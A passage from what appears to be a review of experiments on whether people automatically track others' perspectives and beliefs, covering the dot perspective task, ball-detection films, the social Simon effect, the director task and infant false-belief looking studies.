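In half of Furlanetto's trials, participants had to say how many dots the avatar could see. These trials were randomly mixed with trials about the participants' own view. Someone who has just worked out the avatar's view may keep doing so when the word on the screen changes to "you". They would then be mentalising when they did not need to, but only because the experimenters kept asking about the avatar's view on other trials. This would not show that people automatically compute each other's views in ordinary life. Samson's first experiment had the same weakness, but her third did not.

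The opaque goggles create a further difficulty in a mixed design. Furlanetto and colleagues point out that the avatar in opaque goggles always saw zero dots, so participants could answer questions about its view from memory. They had less reason to notice which way it was facing, which might have made them less sensitive to its direction on own-view trials too. That would remove the interference even if participants never computed the avatar's view on those trials. This can't fully explain every trial, because a third of the trials in the same blocks showed the avatar without goggles, and on those its direction did matter.

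Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, repeated the goggles experiment with Furlanetto's own pictures and 57 adults, about three times the original number. In a version where participants judged only their own view, the slowing was 22 ms when the avatar wore transparent goggles and 49 ms when it wore opaque ones. If people were computing what the avatar saw, the opaque goggles should have eliminated the slowing.

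So far this fits the carry-over explanation, since Furlanetto's pattern disappears without the questions about the avatar's view. But the same 57 people also did an exact repeat of the mixed version, and the pattern did not return as it should have. Opaque goggles again failed to remove the slowing on own-view trials. Conway and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of over 12, meaning that the data were over 12 times as probable if the type of goggles made no difference to the slowing as if it did. By convention, a Bayes factor over 3 counts as evidence.

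Conway and colleagues designed the pair of experiments to catch a carry-over effect and found none. They concluded that Furlanetto's result was more likely a false positive. Their participants had understood the goggles. When they had to judge the avatar's view, opaque goggles changed their response times as one would expect if they knew that the avatar saw nothing.

Conway's result is more trustworthy than Furlanetto's because the sample was larger. It doesn't settle the question, since Gardner and Thorn also list a 2021 goggles study by Fan, Susilo and Low as supporting Furlanetto's result. Carry-over is also still a problem, and it shows more clearly in later experiments that measured errors as well as speed.

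### Telescopes that hide the dots

Strictly speaking, goggles share a weakness with barriers, because people know from experience that others do not react to things when something opaque covers their eyes. Someone who has found out that the red goggles are opaque could apply that knowledge. To avoid this problem, Conway and colleagues needed something transparent that still hides the dots.

The researchers built two telescopes, one green and one yellow, both with clear glass. Their lenses had different focal lengths, and one telescope made an object at a particular distance invisible while leaving the background behind it visible. Participants looked through both, in whichever order they chose, into a small model of the blue room from the computer task. Through one they saw red dots on a blue wall, and through the other only the blue wall. Nobody has had the chance to learn how people behave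 when they look through a telescope that hides objects in this way.

Participants then did the dot perspective task, judging only their own view. In each picture there was a green or yellow telescope at the avatar's eye, or at the point of an arrow. If people compute what the avatar sees, only the avatar with the ordinary telescope should interfere with their judgements. But the 43 participants whom Conway and colleagues analysed showed interference in all four combinations of figure and telescope, and were on average 35 ms slower on inconsistent trials than on consistent ones. The avatar's effect was, if anything, slightly larger with the telescope that hid the dots, and the data were about four times as probable if the telescope made no difference as if it did.

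The experiment works only if participants remember what each telescope does, and many did not. Only 21 of the 43 correctly described the difference at the start and got all 12 questions about it right at the end. The result was the same among those 21, but the evidence was only just above the conventional threshold (Bayes factor 3.3). Another objection is that a fast, automatic system may be unable to take account of such a strange device. This objection applies less to the opaque goggles, because everyone understands them.

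### Showing the digit last

Gardner and Thorn tried to stop the avatar from shifting participants' attention at the moment of answering, rather than changing what the avatar could see. They reversed the last two steps of a trial, showing the picture of the room first and the digit afterwards, so participants responded to a digit in the middle of an otherwise empty screen.

They looked separately at speed and mistakes because of an odd result by Pesimena and Soranzo (2023), who replaced the avatar with a dragon. For some participants, the dragon's tail ended in an arrow pointing the opposite way from its head, so the dragon as a whole did not point anywhere. This dragon no longer slowed people down, but they still made more mistakes on inconsistent trials. Pesimena and Soranzo took the remaining mistakes as a sign of mentalising.

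The table gives Gardner and Thorn's results for own-view trials. In every row but one, the digit came last.

| Experiment and group | People analysed | Extra time on inconsistent trials | Extra mistakes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: avatar | 77 | 15 ms | 3.1 |
| 2: avatar | 41 | 6 ms (not reliable) | 5.1 |
| 2: arrow | 29 | 11 ms (not reliable) | 7.3 |
| 3: avatar, original order | 41 | 83 ms | 5 |
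| 3: avatar, digit last | 38 | −7 ms (not reliable) | 4 |
| 4: avatar, judging both views | 40 | Not reliable | 3 |
| 4: avatar, judging own view only | 40 | Not reliable | −1 (not reliable) |

When the digit came last, the slowing shrank to 15 ms in the first experiment and did not reappear in the next three. The extra mistakes remained, but arrows produced them too. These mistakes disappeared only when participants never had to judge the avatar's view. Gardner and Thorn infer that two domain-general processes are responsible, with shifts of attention causing the slowing and switching between tasks causing the mistakes. On their account, a participant who has to alternate between "you" and "she" sometimes loses track and gives the answer that would have been right for the other view.

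The stronger evidence concerns mistakes. If people automatically computed what the avatar saw and this interfered with their own count, they should have made extra mistakes even when they judged only their own view. They did not, and a Bayes factor of almost 13 favours the absence of this effect. Conway had looked for the same kind of carry-over effect, but in speed rather than mistakes.

The evidence about speed is less decisive than Gardner and Thorn suggest. They say that if the mentalising account were right, the slowing should have persisted when the order was changed. But the digit appeared 1.25 seconds after the room. If computing the avatar's view creates a conflict that takes about 50 ms to resolve, participants could have resolved it long before they had to respond. A brief conflict with any other cause would also be over by then, so the loss of the slowing cannot be used to distinguish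 between the two causes.

The data also warrant caution because Gardner and Thorn tested people online and had to exclude a quarter of those in the second experiment, mostly from the arrow group, after tightening their planned exclusion rule. They report the results under both rules, and that experiment's main conclusions about participants' mistakes are the same either way.

### An object that could be an alien or a mineral

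Arrows look different from people and carry meanings of their own. Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond avatars and arrows*, avoided both problems by showing everyone the same unfamiliar object and varying only what participants believed about it. Some participants read a story in which the object introduced itself as a member of an alien species called Dax. Others learned that it was a mineral with one side that counted as its front.

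Westra and colleagues scored performance by dividing response time by the proportion of correct answers, so a higher score is worse. Someone who takes 750 ms and is right 95% of the time scores 789. In their main comparison, 78 people judged both their own view and what was in front of the object. On own-view trials, a mismatch between the two raised the score by 56 points among those who thought the object was an alien and by 57 among those who thought it was a mineral. Among another 39 people, who had heard about a mineral but not an alien, the increase was 44.

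Westra and colleagues then ran the task again with 56 people who judged only their own view, and found no reliable interference. The increase was 10 points for the alien and zero for the mineral. The earlier results had seemed to support the attention explanation, but in this version neither believing that the object in the middle of the room could see nor its having a front was enough to cause interference.

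Westra and colleagues conclude that switching between tasks caused the interference in their earlier experiments. Participants who have to attend to the object's direction on half the trials find it hard to ignore on the other half. But switching cannot explain why human figures and arrows caused interference in experiments by Samson, Santiesteban, Cole and Conway in which participants judged only their own view. Westra and colleagues suggest that people notice the direction of other people and very familiar symbols by default, but notice the direction of other things only when a task has made it relevant.

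The researchers excluded 30 of 108 people from the main comparison for inaccuracy, and 24 of 63 from the mineral-only experiment, probably because they had tested people in groups and some got distracted. A defender of automatic mentalising could also reply that a fast system might respond to a human shape but not to a story about an alien that the participant read a few minutes earlier.

### A robot

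In *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars*, Blech, Lembcke and colleagues (2025) compared photographs of a person with pictures of a robot that had a head and arm-like limbs but a box for a body and wheels for feet. They expected the person to cause more interference. They ran one experiment with 120 people and a male human avatar, and another with 113 people and a female one. In both experiments, the human and the robot each slowed participants' answers about their own view, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant.

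Blech and colleagues favour the attention explanation because it is simpler. Participants had rated the robot as very unlike a human, and an attention shift does not require them to have treated it as one. But the first experiment is weak evidence that humans and robots have equal effects. The slowing was 0.43 standard deviations for the man and 0.17 for the robot, and the test for whether the type of figure mattered fell just short of significance. In the second experiment the effects were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.32.

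The robot is also a weaker control than a mineral or a fan, because the instructions had participants treat it as something with a view. Own-view and avatar-view trials were mixed, and on half of them participants had to say how many dots the robot could see. Xiao and colleagues had earlier tested Chinese students with a more human-looking robot and found interference from human figures but none from the robot. Blech and colleagues do not have a good explanation for the difference in results.

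### Brain stimulation

Some researchers have tried to decide between the attention and mentalising explanations by looking at brain activity. Schurz and colleagues found in 2015 that people doing the dot perspective task show activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Neuroscientists associate both regions with thinking about other people's minds. But Cole and colleagues point out that the temporoparietal junction also has a role in redirecting attention, so we would expect activity there on either account.

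Interfering with a brain region can also show whether it contributes to performance, which a scan cannot. Santiesteban, Kaur and colleagues stimulated the temporoparietal junction in a 2017 study and concluded that "attentional processes, not implicit mentalizing" account for performance on the task. Stimulation alone does not show which of the region's functions matters, so researchers also need to compare figures that can see, such as avatars, with figures that can't, such as arrows. If stimulation changed only the effect of avatars, that would favour mentalising, while a similar change for both would favour attention.

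### Could attention and mentalising both contribute?

Furlanetto and colleagues do not deny that the avatar shifts attention, but they think such shifts may be necessary for the interference without being sufficient. They also think that shifting attention towards what someone is facing may be part of how people work out what that person sees. They cite experiments by Teufel and colleagues in which people could not help following another person's gaze when they believed the person could see, but could stop themselves when they believed the person could not. People's beliefs about whether someone can see can evidently affect their attention, so the two explanations may be compatible.

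Whether attention shifts and mentalising combine to produce interference in the dot perspective task depends on how they are supposed to combine. If interference requires both a shift of attention and a belief that the avatar can see, it should disappear when the avatar's sight is blocked. Interference disappeared in Furlanetto's and Baker's studies, but not in Cole's or in any of Conway's three experiments.

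If each process instead adds some delay of its own, blocking the avatar's sight should reduce the interference without removing it, and avatars should slow people more than arrows do. Conway and colleagues found no such reduction. There was some evidence in the telescope experiment that avatars had a larger effect than arrows, but the Bayes factor was inconclusive, and the difference was no longer significant once Conway and colleagues allowed for generally slower responses to avatars. In Santiesteban's own-view experiment, the avatar and arrow effects differed by less than 3 ms. A small contribution from mentalising could go undetected in samples of this size, but nobody has shown that there is one.

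Cole and colleagues raise the stranger possibility that people take the avatar's perspective but include in it only what matters for their own task. Because they are looking for dots, they would represent the avatar as seeing dots and ignore any barriers. Apperly and Butterfill expect the fast system they propose to have signature limits, and failing to register what blocks a line of sight could be one. This would explain why closed windows, opaque goggles and trick telescopes so often make no difference to the results.

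If the system credits a figure with a view of whatever it faces, even when the participant knows that the figure sees nothing, then it is tracking the direction the figure faces rather than what it sees. Attention shifts also depend on that direction, and they explain the results with the arrow and the fan as well. To distinguish their proposal from the attention explanation, its defenders would have to name something other than direction that changes the interference. Holland, Shin and Phillips (2021) pooled earlier experiments and coded each separately for attention shifts and mentalising. Their preliminary results favour the attention explanation, since attention was the main predictor of how much people slowed down.

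## Experiments on tracking another's belief, intention or instruction

The dot perspective task concerns what someone can see at the moment, but someone who has left a room still has beliefs about what is in it. Kovács, Téglás and Endress relied on this in their 2010 experiment with the Smurf. Their ball-detection task tests whether adults keep track of another's false belief when it is irrelevant to their own task.

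### Who expects the ball

The films show the Smurf beside a table with a ball and a small upright screen on it. The ball rolls behind the screen and out again, and in some films it leaves the picture. The Smurf walks off at some point and comes back just before the screen falls. Participants press a button as soon as they see the ball, which is there on half the trials regardless of what they or the Smurf would expect from the film.

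| Who expects the ball | The ball's last move | The Smurf at that moment | Participant's belief | Smurf's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Goes behind the screen | Watching | It is there | It is there |
| Only the participant | Goes behind the screen | Away | It is there | It has gone |
| Only the Smurf | Leaves the picture | Away | It has gone | It is there |
| Neither | Leaves the picture | Watching | It has gone | It has gone |

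The critical comparison is between the bottom two rows. In both, participants think the ball has gone, so they are surprised if it turns up. But the 24 adults in the original experiment responded faster when only the Smurf expected the ball than when nobody did, by about half a standard deviation. Kovács and her colleagues concluded that participants had registered the Smurf's belief without meaning to, and that it prepared them for the ball much as their own belief would have.

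On Heyes's memory account, the Smurf's return makes participants less sure that the ball has gone. He returns about two seconds after the ball leaves when only he expects the ball to be there, and about four seconds after it leaves when nobody does. His return should therefore be more disruptive in the first case.

In a second experiment, a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the Smurf, and the difference remained. In a third, the boxes replaced the Smurf throughout and never moved, and the difference disappeared. Heyes points out that boxes that appear suddenly can disrupt memory, which stationary boxes cannot do. The mentalising explanation fits these results equally well. In the second experiment the Smurf had watched the ball and left with a belief about it, while in the third no Smurf was present to form one.

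### The attention check

To make sure participants were watching, Kovács and her colleagues had them press a different button when the Smurf left. Phillips et al. (2015) argued that this attention check produced the result.

They first repeated the original experiment three times, with 150 people in all after exclusions, and found the critical difference every time. They also found, as Kovács had not reported, that when participants themselves expected the ball, they tended to be slower if the character in the film expected it too. If people absorb the character's belief, his expecting the ball should have made them faster. The result is also the opposite of what Jacob predicted from Heyes's memory account.

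In three further experiments, participants had to report that the ball was absent. They were faster when a character wrongly thought it was still there than when he correctly believed it had gone, although tracking his belief should have had the opposite effect. The pattern was the same when participants reported the ball's presence, so it did not seem to depend on what the character believed.

The response times did fit the timing of the attention check, in which participants pressed a button when the character left. In the films that Phillips and colleagues used online, the screen fell after 21.2 seconds. The character left at 16.7 seconds if he and the participant ended up with the same belief, and at 10.8 or 13.2 seconds if they ended up with different ones. In the two slow conditions, participants therefore pressed the first button only 4.5 seconds before they had to be ready to press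 the second. Phillips and colleagues then varied the timing and the character's beliefs independently.

| What they changed | People analysed | Expected if the character's belief matters | Expected if the check's timing matters | Did the original pattern appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the ball from the character | 57 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The check comes when he returns, at the same moment in every film | 79 | Yes | No | No |
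| No character; the check is a lightbulb that comes on at the original times | 56 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The character is present, but the lightbulb's timing is unrelated to his beliefs | 78 and 163 | Yes | No | No |

In the last two experiments, people took about 10 to 12 ms longer to detect the ball for each second later that the lightbulb came on.

The version with a lightbulb and no character is the most informative, because it produced the pattern when there was nobody whose beliefs participants could track. The versions in which the pattern disappeared are easier to question. Participants who no longer had to watch for the character's departure may not have noticed what he had seen, in which case they could not have tracked his belief even if they normally would. Phillips and colleagues claimed only that this task was not evidence that adults track beliefs automatically, and did not claim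 to have shown that they never do.

### Equal timing

Researchers at Ghent University defended the task. One of them, Marcel Brass, had worked with Kovács on a 2014 brain-imaging version that had no attention check. In that version, tracking the character's beliefs was associated with activity in regions linked to thinking about minds, but there were no reliable differences in speed.

Nijhof, Brass and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Mentalizing Ability*, replaced the Smurf with Buzz Lightyear and kept the uneven timing of the original films. Their 28 participants were 7 ms slower when neither they nor Buzz expected the ball than when only Buzz did. But when participants expected it themselves, Buzz's expectation made no reliable difference, so the study reproduced only half of the pattern Phillips had found.

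Nijhof and colleagues also questioned how the attention check could slow people down. Phillips had suggested that people are slow to make a second quick response just after a first, but this effect usually lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most, and the gap in the Ghent films was at least three seconds. This is a good objection to the proposed mechanism but a weaker one to the claim that timing matters, since Phillips observed slower responses after later checks even with gaps of several seconds.

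Participants did the task twice, once with occasional questions about the colour of Buzz's cap and once with occasional questions about what he thought. The average effect was similar, but people who showed a large effect in one version were no more likely to show one in the other (the correlation was −0.02). Nijhof and colleagues also use this result to argue against a timing effect, which they say should have been similar in both versions for each person. But a person's tendency to track beliefs should have been similar too, so the same argument counts against belief tracking. Perhaps a difference of a few milliseconds is too small to measure reliably in one person.

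El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*. They timed every event identically in all the films and kept the attention check at Buzz's departure, so participants still had to watch him when he formed his belief. The 57 people they analysed were 12 ms faster when only Buzz expected the ball than when nobody did. Expecting the ball themselves made them about 30 ms faster.

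Uneven timing therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The evidence for the remaining effect is not strong, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 23 ms. The films also still differed in the path of the ball. When only Buzz expected the ball to be behind the screen, it rolled out after he had left. When nobody expected it there, it had gone before he left, then came back into view and left again while he was away. Participants had probably seen the ball behind the screen more recently in the first case, which might make them readier to see it there again, whatever they thought about Buzz.

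### A Smurf with his back turned

If participants are tracking the Smurf's belief, their responses should depend on whether he sees the ball move. In *Principles of belief acquisition. How we read other minds*, Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues (2024) first repeated the original experiment with 35 people, who were about 6% slower when nobody expected the ball than when only the Smurf did. They then made films in which the Smurf put the ball on the table and turned his back before it moved, so he could not know whether it was behind the screen or had left. Another 34 people watched these films, and the difference was about 11%.

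The simplest conclusion is that the difference does not come from tracking beliefs. Pascarelli and colleagues think it more likely that people do track beliefs but follow unexpected principles, such as assuming that someone near an event knows its basic facts. They acknowledge that the result is a problem for the fast system proposed by Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, himself a co-author of the study. This is because that system should normally credit an agent with something like a belief about an object only if the agent has encountered it.

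They support their view with a version in which participants sometimes had to say whether the Smurf thought the ball was behind the screen. When he had his back turned, 61% of answers still fit what he would have thought if he had been watching, compared with 76% when he was watching. This suggests that people may also overlook what someone can see when they are reasoning deliberately. But participants could only answer yes or no to a question that had no good answer, and some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The evidence on speed from this version was inconclusive.

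Whether the character can act may matter too. *Visibly constraining an agent modulates observers' automatic false-belief tracking* (Low, Edwards and Butterfill, 2020) reports that the critical difference depended on whether the character was free to act. Pascarelli and colleagues shut the Smurf in a plexiglass case, and the difference remained. But participants who expected the ball themselves were slower if the Smurf expected it too, the odd result Phillips had traced to the attention check. Pascarelli and colleagues did not count that experiment as evidence of mentalising.

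### The ball task with a blindfold

Films that differ in what an agent sees usually differ in other ways too. The goggles test avoids this, and *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (Rothmaler, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to beliefs. Participants first learn which colour of blindfold is transparent. A woman then watches an object go into one of two boxes and puts on a blindfold, and the object moves to the other box. The boxes move aside, and participants press a button to show which side the object is on. On half the trials, the object unexpectedly appears in its original location. The woman would expect it there if her blindfold were opaque, so participants who track her belief should respond faster on these trials when the blindfold is opaque than when it is transparent.

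The woman's belief about where the object was did not make participants faster, either online (90 people analysed) or in the laboratory (108). The online data were about seven times as probable if her belief gave no speed advantage as if it gave one, and the laboratory data about 13 times. Participants were still faster when the object was where they themselves expected it. They also understood the blindfolds. In a later task they had to detect which box the woman reached into, and at first they were quicker when she acted on her belief, whether it was true or false.

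Rothmaler and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too demanding. Participants had to remember what the blindfold did, work out what the woman had missed, and infer where she thought the object was. In the laboratory she wore the same blindfold throughout a block of trials, which should have helped, and participants never had to remember more than one blindfold at a time. The objection is still somewhat plausible, because a fast system might use only what is visible. But if the system works that way, the original result is no reason to think it represents beliefs rather than things like who was present when the ball moved.

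There is also some evidence from mouse movements. In an experiment by van der Wel and colleagues, described by Speiger (2025), people moved a cursor to an object that appeared in one of two places. Their movements curved towards the place where another agent falsely believed the object to be. This result doesn't depend on pressing a button when somebody leaves, so the attention-check explanation doesn't apply to it. In 2015, it was the only other evidence of automatic false-belief tracking in adults that Phillips and colleagues knew of.

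### A partner or a brush

Researchers have also asked whether people automatically represent what a partner intends to do. They use a variant of the Simon task. In the standard task, one person presses a left button for red and a right button for green. The colour's position on the screen is irrelevant, but people respond faster when the colour appears on the same side as the correct button. This compatibility effect usually disappears if the person has only the right button and does nothing when red appears.

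Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz found in 2003 that the effect returned when people had a partner. With someone else on the left responding to red, people were again faster to press for green when it appeared on the right, though their own task was the same as when they sat alone. Psychologists call this the social Simon effect. On the mentalising interpretation, people represent the partner's intention to press the left button for red, so they have two intentions in mind, as they do when they work both buttons themselves. Consistent with this, the effect is larger when the partner is friendly, or is a robot that the experimenters describe as "active and intelligent" rather than purely mechanical.

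Heyes favours a spatial explanation. Someone with a single button has no particular reason to think of it as the right-hand one until there is a partner on their left. Once they code their response as "right", a green light on the left conflicts with it. If this is correct, anything noticeable enough on the left should have the same effect.

In 2011, Dolk and colleagues tested for the compatibility effect using a moving brush attached to a metal box in place of a partner. People sitting alone showed the effect when the device was on their left but not when it was absent. In 2010, Guagnano, Rusconi and Umiltà had found that the effect disappeared when a partner worked in plain view but beyond arm's reach.

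The result with the brush shows that the effect doesn't require a partner's intentions, although they could still add to it when there is a partner. In the experiment with the distant partner, that partner intended to press the same button for the same colour, so the effect should have survived if representing this intention were enough to produce it.

The robot result is harder to explain. Heyes suggests that people pay more attention to a robot if they think it is intelligent, and so are more likely to code their response in relation to it. This is plausible, but researchers would need to measure attention separately. Otherwise, they could use attention to explain any effect of beliefs about a partner's mind.

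### Triangles, faces and cars

Zwickel (2009) tested whether people register left and right from another's point of view. Participants watched two triangles that drifted at random, chased each other or danced, or moved in ways that observers describe as mocking or coaxing. Occasionally a dot appeared beside the larger triangle, and participants pressed a button to say whether it was to the left or right of the triangle from their own viewpoint.

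If we treat the triangle's sharpest corner as its front, its left and right match the viewer's when it points up the screen and are reversed when it points down. Participants were slower when the triangle pointed down, but only if the triangles seemed to be interacting. Participants seem to have taken the triangle's perspective once they saw it as an agent.

The rival explanation is object-centred spatial coding, in which people can code a location relative to an object's axes as well as their own. A dot on the viewer's right may be on the triangle's left, and these two codes conflict whether or not the triangle has a point of view.

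To test whether such coding requires an agent, Pick and colleagues used pictures of Marilyn Monroe's face and a Volkswagen Beetle, each tilted 90 degrees to one side. A target appeared above or below the middle of the picture. When the picture was tilted to the right, a target above the middle was on the object's left, and people responded to it faster if the instructions assigned it to the left hand. Both the face and the car produced this effect. The result was similar with a side view of the car, which looks less like a face than the front does.

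This shows that object-centred coding can occur without mentalising, but it does not explain why the randomly moving triangles had no effect. Heyes suggests that chasing and dancing make the triangle's sharp corner more noticeable. One could test this with a triangle that moves alone and always travels point first. If people are slower when it points down, even with no other triangle for it to chase or coax, that would support her explanation.

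### The director and the camera

In all these experiments, participants could ignore the other agent. In the director task of Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), they have to follow instructions from a person called the director, who cannot see some of the objects in a grid. If the grid holds three cups and only the participant can see the smallest, a director who asks for the small cup must mean the smaller of the two she can see. Adults often make the egocentric error of choosing the smallest cup, which only they can see.

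Such errors may reflect a failure to hold back a response, although psychologists have taken them as a sign that adults do not reliably use what they know about other minds. People can know that the director can't see a cup and still reach for it because it fits her words so well. Heyes also notes that if the task does involve mentalising, it is probably the explicit kind, given the task's pace and use of language, in which case the results provide little evidence about automatic mentalising.

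Correct choices are ambiguous too. Paula Rubio-Fernández proposed in 2017 that people can manage the task through selective attention, by ignoring every compartment that is closed on the director's side and choosing the best match from the rest. Once they had worked out which compartments to ignore, they would not need to think about the director's view again.

In a 2015 study, Santiesteban, Shah, White and Bird replaced the director with a camera. According to Heyes, performance followed the same pattern with the camera as with the director, in both autistic and non-autistic adults. A camera has no beliefs, so people can evidently do the task by working out what is in view from a particular place. They might instead imagine a person looking at the camera's pictures, much as Jacob suggested that people treat an arrow as somebody's signal, but this explanation would need separate evidence,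 as Jacob's did.

An earlier study had also found that autistic people did no worse than others on the director task. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the camera experiment, because the autistic participants may have been mentalising successfully. An experiment could separate mentalising from both selective attention and line of sight by having the director put one of the cups into a closed compartment before the task starts. She would then know about a cup she couldn't see, and participants who ignored every closed compartment would sometimes pick the wrong cup.

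## Where infants, toddlers and adults look

Researchers test infants by recording where they look and for how long, because infants can't press a button when a ball appears or hand someone the small cup when asked. Much of the evidence that children understand false beliefs before age two comes from these recordings.

### Looking longer and looking ahead

In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers measure how long infants watch a scene before looking away. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers show different infants different endings and compare the times. For example, infants who have watched someone reach for one of two toys look longer if she then reaches for the other one, even when the toys have swapped places. They seem to have expected her to want the same toy.

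In an anticipatory-looking test, an eye-tracker usually records where a child looks first, before a person acts, and how long the child looks at each place. A few practice trials show the child what the person wants and when the person is about to act.

Longer looking shows that something about an event held the infant's attention, but not what the infant had expected. Where a child looks before an event reveals a more definite expectation, provided the child makes predictions at all. But a child may look at a box just because there is a toy in it, regardless of who is about to open it.

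### The watermelon and the two boxes

The current debate began with a violation-of-expectation test, the infant experiment over which Jacob challenged Heyes. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested 56 infants aged about 15 months. Each infant watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reach into that box on two more trials. One of four events followed, and the woman then reached into either the green or the yellow box and paused with her hand inside.

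| What happens before the reach | Where the toy is | Where the woman thinks it is | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the yellow box slide towards the green one and back | green | green | yellow |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box | yellow | yellow | green |
| The toy moves to the yellow box while she is away | yellow | green | yellow |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box, and it moves back while she is away | green | yellow | green |

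In all four conditions, infants looked longer when the woman reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy. Three simple rules cannot explain this. If infants had expected her to reach for the toy wherever it was, they would have shown the opposite pattern in the last two rows. If they had expected her to repeat her earlier reaches, they would have looked longer every time she reached into the yellow box. If they had expected her to reach for whatever she had last seen move, they would have looked longer in the first row when she reached into the green box.

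In Onishi and Baillargeon's study, only seven infants saw each combination of event and reach, so each comparison was between two groups of seven. The researchers excluded another 14 infants, four of them because their looking times were far from the average for their condition.

Onishi and Baillargeon recognised that infants might have followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They preferred to credit the infants with an understanding of belief, partly because of their theory that children are born with a system for explaining actions by mental states, but that theory is what is in dispute. They also cited experiments they had presented at conferences, in which infants could predict where someone would search even if she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues. This is the right kind of evidence, because infants who relied on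 the rule could not predict where someone would search if she hadn't seen where the object went.

### A ball that leaves the scene

Wendy Clements and Josef Perner tested children's anticipatory looking in 1994. They told children a story, wondered aloud where the character would look, and found that those younger than about two years and 11 months did not look at the correct place. In *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) suspected that the word "where" had drawn the children's eyes to the hidden object, so they made a test without speech and removed the object before the children had to make a prediction.

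In their films, a woman sits behind a panel that has two windows, with a box in front of each. A puppet bear puts a ball in one of the boxes. Both windows light up, a chime sounds, and 1.75 seconds later the woman reaches through the window behind the ball's box. After two practice trials, each child saw one of two test films.

- In the first, the bear puts the ball in the left box and then moves it to the right one while the woman watches. A phone rings and she turns round. The bear takes the ball away, so she should still think it is in the right box.
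- In the second, the bear puts the ball in the left box, the phone rings and the woman turns round. The bear moves the ball to the right box and then takes it away, so she should still think it is in the left box.

The woman then turns back and the windows light up. Of the 20 children analysed, all about 25 months old, 17 looked first at the correct window, including nine of the ten who saw the first film and eight of the ten who saw the second. On average, children looked at the correct window for 956 ms and the other one for 496 ms. Children looking for the ball in the last box it had been in would have looked at the right-hand window in both films. The woman wore a visor, and ten adults who saw only the moments after she turned back could not tell which window she would open.

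Southgate and colleagues excluded another 16 children, 11 of them because they had not looked at the correct window in the second practice trial. This requirement makes sense, since a child who does not predict the woman's actions cannot show what they think she believes. But there are only two windows, so a child who looked at one at random would pass half the time.

### Adults who pass the spoken tests

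The film needs no words, so researchers can show it to adults too. In *Mindblind eyes*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009) used the task with 17 non-autistic adults and 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now include under autism. The groups were similar in age and IQ. All the autistic adults passed two standard false-belief tests, and they scored almost as well as the non-autistic adults on Strange Stories (13.2 against 13.6).

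Senju and colleagues scored each person from −1, if they looked only at the wrong window, to 1, if they looked only at the correct one, with zero meaning no preference. Non-autistic adults averaged 0.42 and autistic adults almost exactly zero. The researchers concluded that autistic people do not attribute beliefs spontaneously, but can learn to reason about them when a task requires it.

The evidence from first looks was weaker. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults looked first at the correct window, compared with eight of the 19 autistic adults, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The autistic adults also spent less time looking at the woman's face (1.9 seconds against 3.1), but Senju and colleagues found that the time people spent looking at her face was not associated with how much they looked at the correct window.

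### Explanations without false belief

Heyes bases her explanation of the infant study on novelty. Novelty alone would make infants look longer at the less familiar yellow reach in all four conditions, but in two of them they looked longer at the green one, so Heyes also needs her proposals about movement and memory. Novelty also cannot explain Southgate's result, because it does not predict where children will look before anything has happened.

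In 2005, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants associate the woman, the toy and the place where they last saw the two together, and that they look longer at a new combination because it takes more effort to process. This explanation fits all four of Onishi and Baillargeon's conditions, but it fits Southgate's second film less well. In that film, the woman is still in view, with her back turned, when the ball goes into the right-hand box. If her presence were enough to form an association, children should have looked right, but eight out of ten looked left. Perner and Ruffman could reply that the association forms only while she is facing the ball, but then it depends on something very close to what she can see.

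They also proposed the rule that people search where they last saw a thing. It predicts the same looks as an understanding of belief in both experiments, and Southgate and colleagues conceded that they had not ruled it out. They thought this explanation unlikely, because it would take a great many rules to explain everything two-year-olds do that seems to involve mental states. A child who uses this rule must still keep track of what the woman has seen, or at least of what was in front of her eyes. The rule could therefore explain the looks without an understanding of belief, but not necessarily without any mentalising.

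Another possibility is that children think of the woman as ignorant rather than mistaken. Ruffman found in 1996 that young children expect ignorant people to get things wrong, as in perceptual access reasoning. Logically, neither reach should surprise them, because someone who doesn't know where a toy is might reach into either box. But when only one box is wrong, expecting a mistake leads to the same prediction as attributing a false belief. In Southgate's films the ball has gone and both boxes are wrong, so a child who thinks only that the woman will make a mistake has no reason to prefer either window.

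Finally, Heyes suggests that the phone and the woman's turning head may distract children, so that they miss or forget what the bear does next. They would then look where the ball was when the phone rang, which is the correct box in both films, the right-hand one in the first and the left-hand one in the second. Distraction might also explain the result with autistic adults. If they paid less attention to the woman, her movement would have distracted them less, and they would have remembered that the ball had gone. Against this, researchers found no link between looking at her face and looking at the correct window, though they could easily have missed one in groups of 17 and 19.

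### What the blindfolds exclude

Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?*, applied the logic of the goggles test to infants. Some 18-month-olds first wore an opaque blindfold, while others wore a trick one that looked opaque but was transparent. They then watched a film in which a woman wore the same kind of blindfold as they had while a puppet removed an object from its place. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, but not those who had worn the trick one, looked in anticipation as if they expected her to act on a false belief about where the object was.

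The two groups watched the same events, so anything that depends only on what was on the screen should have affected them equally. Senju and colleagues also kept infants from seeing themselves or anyone else wearing the blindfolds beforehand, so the infants could not learn how blindfolded people behave.

| Explanation | Onishi and Baillargeon's four conditions | Southgate's two films | Should the infant's experience of the blindfold matter? |
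|---|---|---|---|
| The child attributes a false belief | Fits | Fits | Yes |
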